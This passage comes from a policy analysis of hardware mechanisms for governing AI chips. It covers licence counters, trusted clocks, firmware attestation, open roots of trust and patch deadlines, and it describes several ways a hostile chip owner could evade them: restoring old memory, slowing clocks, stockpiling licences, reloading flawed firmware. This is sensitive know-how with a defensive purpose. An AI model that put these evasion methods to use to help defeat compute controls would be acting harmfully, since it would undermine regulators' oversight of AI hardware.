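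O'Gara and colleagues suggest a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the count one last time when the power fails. An owner who opens the machine might disconnect the capacitor, so they also consider rounding the count up at each start. In practice, the chip could deduct the next hour from its stored balance before starting that hour's work. An honest owner would then lose up to an hour of allowance in an unexpected power cut, compared with up to 6.6 days under Petrie's design.

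The owner must still be unable to restore an old balance. Storage chips in many phones have a small area for this purpose, called the replay-protected memory block. The storage chip shares a secret key with the processor, numbers each write and rejects any message with an old number. When the processor reads the data back, it sends a fresh random number with the request, so that nobody can substitute a recorded answer. A similar arrangement between a GPU and its flash memory would stop an owner from simply copying and restoring the contents. But it would add another key for the owner to steal, and the manufacturer would have to build the arrangement into the board.

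For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposed that the regulator approve each start by signing a fresh random request from the chip, much as his locks would later require. The regulator could sign immediately for a chip it had already authorised, and the chip would need no record of past licences.

| Where the record is | What an owner might try | Cost to an honest owner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flash memory | Restore an old copy and reuse every licence | Almost none |
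| Fuses | Cut off the voltage that writes them, or make the chip misread them | Long licences, and a lost balance at each restart |
| Replay-protected flash | Extract the shared key, or alter the memory in a laboratory | Extra hardware, and up to an hour's allowance lost after a power cut |
| No record, with a new request at each start | Make the chip's random number generator repeat itself | No restart until the regulator replies |

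A data centre with no network would have the most trouble with the last method, because someone would have to carry requests out and licences in after every restart. Petrie's 2025 paper on off-switches proposes satellite links or "physical transport of storage devices" for emergencies, and licences that last for days so that staff have time to restore a broken connection. Long licences would help only the chips that kept running during the failure.

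### Licences saved for later

Stored licences let a chip keep running after the regulator has stopped issuing them. With six of Petrie's sample licences in storage, it could run for about 40 more days. If it had just started another when the supply stopped, it could run for about 46. In general, a chip with s stored licences of L days each can run for up to

(s + 1) × L

| Length of each licence | None stored | Two stored | Six stored |
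|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days |
| 6.6 days | 7 days | 20 days | 46 days |
| 18 days | 18 days | 54 days | 126 days |

A smuggled chip that came with six licences would be of little use to a buyer in China, because forty days is less than 4% of the three-year working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume. The unused licences would survive the journey, however, because switching off the chip erases only the one in use.

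Stockpiling licences matters much more if a government wants to halt AI development in an emergency, one of the purposes *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives for licensing. If 10,000 H100s each had six stored licences and averaged 40% of their top speed, they could still perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a training run above the European threshold. If a shortage of fuses made 18-day licences necessary, six of them would last long enough for most of the large training runs the regulator might want to stop.

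An owner can also build up a larger stock of licences than the regulator intended. If he receives a licence for every 6.6 days but runs his chips only half the time, after a year he will have about 27 unused licences per chip, enough for six months of continuous work. Petrie suggests that the regulator could require an attestation that the chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more. He rates this protection as medium importance, which is reasonable for export controls but too low for an emergency halt. The attestation relies on the chip's device key and firmware, so an owner who had defeated either could falsely report that he had used licences he still held.

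The regulator can't remove the reserve without harming honest owners, because the same stored licences keep their chips running when the network or the licensing office fails. Petrie would let the regulator choose the number of licences per chip to balance the risk of stockpiling against the need to keep chips running. Approving each start would limit stockpiling more strictly, because a licence would work only for a request that the chip had already made.

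### How a chip could tell the date

An expiry date would stop old licences from working without any report from the owner, but the chip would need to know what day it is. Most computers use a small clock circuit, a quartz crystal and a battery to keep the date while switched off. An owner who can open the machine can remove the battery or replace the crystal with a slower one. If the clock ran at half speed, a 30-day licence would last 60 days.

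O'Gara and colleagues propose a clock that corrects itself for changes in temperature and pressure, with sensors that detect interference and trigger a response, such as deleting the chip's licensing keys. Protecting such a clock from an owner who alters its surroundings or power supply is still an open research problem. The system would also have to distinguish an attack from a flat battery, or an honest owner could lose a $30,000 chip because a cheap part failed.

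The server can also supply the chip with a steady clock signal, but the owner controls the server. A chip could compare that signal with an oscillator in its own silicon. Simple on-chip oscillators drift with temperature and voltage, so this check would catch an owner who halved the speed of the server's signal but might miss one who slowed it by a few per cent. That could be good enough for licensing, since a 5% error would extend a 30-day licence by only about a day and a half. The comparison works only while the chip has power, so it can't show how long the chip spent in a warehouse.

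A chip with a network connection could get the date from a server that signs the current time together with a random number from the chip. The host can't change the date in the reply but can deliver the reply late, which would leave the chip's clock behind. The chip could limit the error by refusing replies that took longer than, say, a minute. Without a network, the chip would have only the dates in the licences it received. If each licence carried its date of issue, the chip could reject any that had expired before the newest date it had received. But an owner with a stockpile could use his licences in order, and the chip couldn't detect that the last of them had expired months earlier.

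Researchers have studied this problem mostly on CPUs, where programs in protected environments also need to know the time. Their results are discouraging for anyone hoping to reuse an existing solution. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) explains that Intel SGX, which shields a single program from the rest of the computer, does not protect the clock. Intel offered a function that gave SGX programs a trusted time, but deprecated it in 2020.

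Another approach takes the time from a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip in many computers. The owner can configure its clock to drift from real time by up to 32.5%. If the clock ran 32.5% slow, a 30-day licence would last about 44 days.

Triad, the system that Bettinger and colleagues tested, has protected programs on different machines keep time together, with a remote time server as the reference. Its developers had not released their code, so the researchers wrote their own version. Without an attack, the clocks typically drifted by about 110 parts per million, which would add only about five minutes to a 30-day licence. A malicious host could make the clock of the protected program on its machine run at the wrong speed. The program calibrates its clock by asking the time server to wait for a set period before replying, and the host can delay some replies and not others.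 If a reply due after one second arrived a tenth of a second late, and shorter waits were unaffected, the clock would run about 9% slow.

A fast clock poses a different danger. Programs in Triad adopt the latest time they receive from one another, so one compromised machine can set honest machines' clocks far ahead, and those machines then pass the error on. If chips relied on a similar system for their licences, a saboteur could make a law-abiding company's licences expire early.

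*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) presents a replacement that resists these attacks. Each program corrects its clock in small steps against the time server and uses the other machines only to check for agreement, so one machine can't reset another's clock. In tests, drift stayed within the usual standard for network time, about 1.3 seconds a day.

TriHaRd requires that an attacker control fewer than half the machines in the group. That is a reasonable assumption when the machines belong to different companies, but an owner-adversary controls every server in his data centre. He could also disconnect the time server, and the programs would then stop giving out the time. This failure would be safe if the chip treated a missing date as an expired licence, but under that rule a chip in a data centre with no outside connection would never work.

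Newer protected environments, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, cover a whole virtual machine and protect its clock even from the software that runs the server. Bettinger and colleagues consider this timekeeping stronger than SGX's, although these environments include more code for an attacker to exploit. They still don't solve the problem for an offline licence, because the protected clock counts from a starting point and has no independent record of the date. After a power cut, the machine has to get the date from somewhere else. An owner could also get around a licence check on the CPU by moving the GPU to a different server.

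## Can the lower layers be inspected, and repaired after a flaw?

Counters and clocks inside a chip are only as trustworthy as the firmware and circuits behind them, and chip makers show outsiders very little of either. Attestation solves part of the problem by letting a regulator confirm, from measurements that match the manufacturer's list, that a chip runs firmware the manufacturer released. That firmware may still contain mistakes or functions the manufacturer added on purpose. A company that added a hidden command would publish the fingerprint of the altered program, and every chip would match. Nvidia's 2021 test driver carried a genuine signature but switched off the mining limit.

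### Who writes the list, and who can dispute it

Nvidia issues its reference measurements in files called reference integrity manifests, one for each firmware or driver release, and anyone can download them. An IETF working page describes the contents of the manifest for one firmware version of the ConnectX-7 network card. The manifest contains four 512-bit fingerprints and a short number that Nvidia does not document for this card. Nvidia signs the file, runs the service that distributes it, and issues the signer's certificate, which is valid until the end of 2039.

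A fingerprint can confirm that firmware matches a listed version, but nobody can reconstruct the firmware from it. A regulator who suspects a hidden function therefore has no code to inspect, and an owner whose chip fails the check despite being sound can only ask Nvidia to correct its list of fingerprints.

A second list would reduce this dependence. An independent laboratory could receive the source code in confidence, compile it, and confirm that the result has the fingerprint Nvidia published. It would then sign its own manifest, and the regulator would accept only firmware on both lists. The laboratory could use Nvidia's file format for network cards, which follows a public draft standard, according to Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. That format allows unsigned manifests, which a regulator would have to refuse. The scheme works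 only if compiling the same code twice gives identical files, which manufacturers have to arrange deliberately. Urgent fixes would also have to wait for the laboratory.

A public log would address a different danger, a special firmware version that a manufacturer signs for one customer or government. CHIPS Alliance (2026), an industry group for open chip designs, includes a proposal for such a log in its programme for an October conference. The proposal covers management controllers, whose firmware now ships as one large signed file. Engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense would divide that file into packages and record each in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. If verifiers rejected any package missing from the log, a secret version would either fail the check or become visible to everyone. The log would not show whether a package was harmless.

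### Sound GPUs that fail the check

Attestation can also fail for honest owners. When part of the memory on certain Hopper GPUs becomes faulty, Nvidia's diagnostic software can blow fuses that permanently switch off the faulty channel, so the GPU doesn't have to be sent back. The GPU then works normally, but its measurements change. Drivers before version 550.127.05 don't recognise the change, so attestation fails with a message about mismatched measurements. Nvidia says in an advisory that these failures are not a security vulnerability, and tells customers to upgrade the driver. Until they do, they can show the advisory to their security teams.

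A security team that knows its own machines can accept that explanation, but an owner who had altered his firmware would give a regulator the same one. Nvidia's advisory doesn't identify which measurements change, so the regulator couldn't use them to tell this owner from an honest one. The advisory is also unclear about which drivers are affected, because its title stops at version 550.90.12 while its list includes 550.113.

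Nvidia gives no figure for how many GPUs it has repaired this way. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 GPUs had repaired memory and an old driver, and that owners had tampered with another 50. Then 1,050 GPUs would fail attestation, about one in 21 of them because of tampering. If each failure took an official one day to resolve, one person would need nearly five years to clear them all. The ten employees whom the Congressional Budget Office expected the Chip Security Act to require would need about half a year. Under a licensing rule that stopped any chip that failed attestation, the 1,000 sound GPUs, worth $30 million at $30,000 each, would sit idle in the meantime.

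Asking the owner to upgrade the driver and try again would settle most cases, since a repaired GPU should then pass. But this would also give a dishonest owner time to reload approved firmware. A regulator would have to keep a record of first failures and look for owners with suspiciously many.

The tracking tool that Nvidia now requires of some foreign cloud providers avoids this false alarm because it doesn't attest Hopper firmware. Newer chips may well cause other false alarms, since any legitimate repair that changes a chip's measurements can trigger one if the list isn't updated in time.

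### Open designs

Outsiders can gain confidence in closed layers in several ways, which reach different parts of the chip.

| Method | Mistakes in the boot ROM | Changes made at the factory | Firmware loaded later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the design | Anyone can look for them before production | Not covered | Covered only if that firmware is public too |
| Mathematical proof of the code | Rules out whole classes of mistake | Not covered | Practical mainly for small programs |
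| Outside audit of the code | Finds some | Not covered | Covers one version at a time |
| Attack trial on finished chips | Finds some | Finds few, and by luck | Covers one version at a time |
| Photographing the circuits of sampled chips | Can show whether the ROM matches the published code | Covered, if the sample and the comparison are good | Not covered |

The most advanced open design is OpenTitan, a root of trust that Google and its partners have developed over seven years and that the British non-profit lowRISC maintains. It has shipped in Chromebooks since March 2026, and Google said in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) that its own data centres would start using it later that year. Google says its tests cover more than 90% of the design, with over 40,000 run every night. Customers can review the design, and can buy the chip or have it made.

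That first chip is a separate component, so a GPU on the same board would still start from its own boot ROM. OpenTitan (2026) also has a version for building into larger chips, called Darjeeling. According to OpenTitan's *Since 2018*, the chip company Rivos sent a design containing Darjeeling to the factory in October 2025.

Caliptra is closer to what an AI chip would need. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded it in 2022 as a block that any manufacturer can build into a processor, where it establishes the chip's identity and measures its firmware. Bryankel (2025), in *Caliptra 2.1*, reported for Microsoft that the complete version 2.1 has 1,640,145 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, excluding memory, that is about 0.008% of the transistors on an H100, so size is no reason to omit it.

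Companies were starting to use Caliptra in 2026. According to a press release by PUFsecurity (2026), which supplies components for it, Caliptra is in products from several memory makers and from ASPEED, a Taiwanese firm whose management controllers are in many servers. Google says it uses Caliptra in its chips' roots of trust. Rambus sells a security block that adds protected memory and defences against physical attack around an unmodified Caliptra core. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* explained that an open specification alone isn't enough to get a chip certified. Nvidia helped found the project, but the code of the security processor that starts its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs remains closed.

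Anyone can analyze Caliptra's hardware code without permission because it is open. In May 2026, Caspia Technologies (2026) ran its analysis software over the 300,000 lines of code and reported 10 critical and more than 50 high-priority findings. It described only one type of problem, a way of encoding the chip's internal states that makes it easier for a disturbance to push the chip into a protected state. Caspia sells the software, and nobody appears to have confirmed the findings publicly, so the count may be inflated. But the weakness is relevant to an owner-adversary, who can disturb a chip's power supply as often as he likes. No outside company could run the same analysis on Nvidia's security processor, because its design is closed.

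An open root of trust only measures the firmware above it. If Nvidia put Caliptra in a GPU, an official could be more confident that the measurement was accurate, but the firmware it measured would still be closed. Chips sold as open may also keep some parts closed. *Baochip-1x* (Posch, 2026) describes a new chip for high-assurance uses as "mostly-open".

### Proofs and paid attacks

Nvidia has improved some of its closed firmware by rewriting it in another programming language. In late 2018 a small team took three months to convert nearly all the code of two pieces of security software from C, the usual language for firmware, to SPARK. SPARK lets programmers state in the code what a program must do, and software then proves mathematically that the program can't commit certain errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. With more work, programmers can also prove that it does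 exactly what its specification requires. AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development* reports that Nvidia now uses SPARK in boot ROM code and in the code that checks the GPU's firmware image. AdaCore sells SPARK tools, but a description on Nvidia's site of a talk by AdaCore's Ochem (2020), *Exterminating Buffer Overflows and Other Embarrassing Vulnerabilities with SPARK Ada on Tegra*, confirms that Nvidia began looking at SPARK in 2018.

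The boot ROM is the best place to use SPARK. In April 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch. The code copied data without properly checking its length, the kind of mistake that SPARK is designed to exclude. Nintendo had already sold more than 14 million consoles and could fix the flaw only in those it had not yet made.

However, a proof assumes that the processor carries out each instruction correctly, so it doesn't protect against power-supply attacks like the one on the Tegra X2. The specification can also be wrong, or can include a function that a regulator would object to. Nvidia uses SPARK mainly for small programs, so the proofs probably don't cover most of the much larger program that manages the GPU. They would be more useful to a regulator if Nvidia gave an auditor the code, because the auditor could rerun them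 instead of relying on Nvidia's claims.

OpenTitan plans to address the same class of errors in hardware. Its next chip will offer CHERI, a technique in which the processor blocks any access to memory outside the limits attached to an address. This would protect code that nobody has proved correct, although customers can choose not to use it.

Attack trials can test the assumptions behind security proofs. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, attacked finished OpenTitan chips with lasers and electromagnetic pulses and by measuring the signals they give off. It assumed a strong attacker with physical access to the chip, which is the right assumption when the chip's owner is the adversary. The laboratory has the highest certificate available under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, but that certificate covers the site, not the chip. *Laboratory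 Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, Fraunhofer AISEC's paper on the work, doesn't identify any flaw the team found or report how long any attack took, so a regulator couldn't use it to estimate the cost per chip. The test tools are public, so another laboratory could repeat the work.

Such trials are rare for the processors that matter most here. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that Nvidia had no programme for paying people who report flaws, and that companies with one seldom offer more than $100,000 even for the worst hardware flaws. A smuggler with 10,000 chips who spent 1% of their price on a way around the controls would be paying thirty times that. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. A shorter list for Nvidia could mean that fewer people have looked.

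### Checking the finished silicon

None of these methods shows that the factory built the chip as designed. Inspectors who photograph the circuits of sampled chips, as Petrie and others propose, have to match the photographs with the design, which engineers write as code. Baker and colleagues list this matching as an unsolved problem. Matching also requires the manufacturer to disclose the design, which for a leading GPU is among the company's most valuable secrets.

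Photographs of a chip can miss small changes. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues designed a sabotaged version of a random number generator like the one in Intel's processors. They altered only the chemical treatment of some transistors and left every wire in place, so ordinary optical inspection would have found nothing wrong. Other researchers later showed that an electron microscope could reveal such changes. An inspector who knows what to look for may succeed, but the inspection becomes slower and more expensive. Open designs help mainly by giving inspectors something to compare the photographs with.

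### Two states and one manufacturer

If the United States and China both used Nvidia GPUs and each wanted to check the other's data centres, they would have different reasons for doubt.

| Check | What the checking state would fear | What the owner's state would fear |
|---|---|---|
| Washington checks Nvidia chips in China | Chinese laboratories defeat the chips | Nvidia has hidden a way to spy on the chips or stop them |
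| Beijing checks Nvidia chips in the United States | Nvidia signs false firmware or certifies false keys on Washington's orders | Very little |

Washington has the easier position, because it needs Nvidia's chips to resist tampering only by their owners. If a Chinese company made the chips, the positions would reverse.

An open design would remove part of the objection. ABI Research lists Futurewei, the American research arm of Huawei, and the Chinese chip-design firm VeriSilicon among Caliptra's members. But Caliptra's four founders make up its technical committee and settle major questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). Three American companies can therefore overrule everyone else. China could build its own chips from the published design without their permission, but Washington would then have to trust a Chinese factory.

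Petrie and colleagues propose that every party monitor the guarantee processor's supply chain until all are satisfied. That is conceivable for a small processor that several countries could make with older equipment, but much harder for the AI chip itself, because most of the best ones come from one company's factories in Taiwan. For now, neither state has good grounds for accepting the other's chips based on a signature.

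### Flaws that outlive the patch

Inspection will not find every flaw, so repair matters too. Since nobody can patch a boot ROM, a regulator who learned of a serious flaw in one could only stop accepting reports from chips of that design, add inspections, or pay for new chips.

Manufacturers can patch firmware, but Petrie pointed out that any chip last updated before the flawed release came out can still use that release. An owner therefore doesn't have to be running the flawed version when the flaw becomes public. If version 5 has a flaw and version 6 repairs it, for example, an owner whose chip is still on version 4 can install version 5.

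| Chip's counter | How it got there | Can the owner load version 5? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Last updated before version 5 came out | Yes, as an ordinary upgrade |
| 5 | Already runs version 5 | Yes |
| 5 | Runs version 6, which didn't raise the counter | Yes, once the regulator has finished checking |
| 6 | Runs version 6, which raised the counter | No |

The third row could mislead a regulator who looks only at the version a chip is running. Petrie therefore wanted the attestation report to include the counter itself, and suggested adding it where it was missing. Manufacturers have a reason not to raise the counter with every release, because a customer who finds a fault in the new version could not go back to the old one.

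Honest owners also take time to update, because they have to test new firmware and take machines out of service. Outdated firmware is therefore weak evidence at first that an owner wants to keep the flaw. Suppose a fleet of 100,000 chips includes 1,000 whose owners want to keep the flaw, and honest owners update a fifth of their not-yet-updated chips each month.

| Months after the fix | Honest chips not yet updated | Hostile chips not yet updated | Hostile share of chips not updated |
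|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 6 | 26,000 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 12 | 6,800 | 1,000 | 13% |
| 24 | 470 | 1,000 | 68% |

These figures are invented, but the pattern would hold for any fleet in which honest owners update steadily. A regulator who acted after six months would mostly punish slow but honest companies. If the regulator waited two years, hostile owners could use the flaw for most of the three-year working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume. A firm deadline, with help for owners who miss it, would produce a useful signal much sooner. The calculation also assumes that hostile chips report their true version, but an owner who has exploited the flaw may be able to falsify that report.

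Patching can work when it reaches most devices, as it has with phones. Baker and colleagues quote a finding that publicly known methods of removing an iPhone's restrictions now work only on phones that have gone several years without an update. But an iPhone owner who wants to remove the restrictions can decline the update, as a chip smuggler would.

### Who can make an owner update

Nvidia bundles newer firmware with its newest driver, which puts milder pressure on owners to update than the legal orders and purchase conditions that Petrie suggested would. The owner of a smuggled cluster could still run an old driver for years if it handled his work well enough.

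Designers of open roots of trust are instead giving buyers control over firmware updates. Google advertises that OpenTitan's "ownership transfer" puts buyers "in full control" of their update schedule, and Caliptra 2.1 has a similar feature. This benefits cloud companies, since no supplier can force untested firmware onto their machines. A regulator would need to remove this feature from any chip meant to restrain its owner, and buyers would then lose one of the protections that attract them to open designs.

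Where no authority can compel the owner to install updates, only the chip can enforce them. FlexHEG's guarantee processor would block a chip that missed a scheduled update, and Petrie and colleagues would let the authorities shorten or lengthen the interval between updates as circumstances changed. But a shorter interval would presumably reach the chip in an update too, so a hostile owner could delay installing it until the old deadline.

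The deadline is also code, and a flaw in the guarantee processor's firmware might let the owner remove it. A three-month interval therefore works only if the owner needs more than three months to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack. OpenTitan warned in July 2026 that people were already using AI to find and exploit new vulnerabilities, so an interval that looks safe today may soon be too long.
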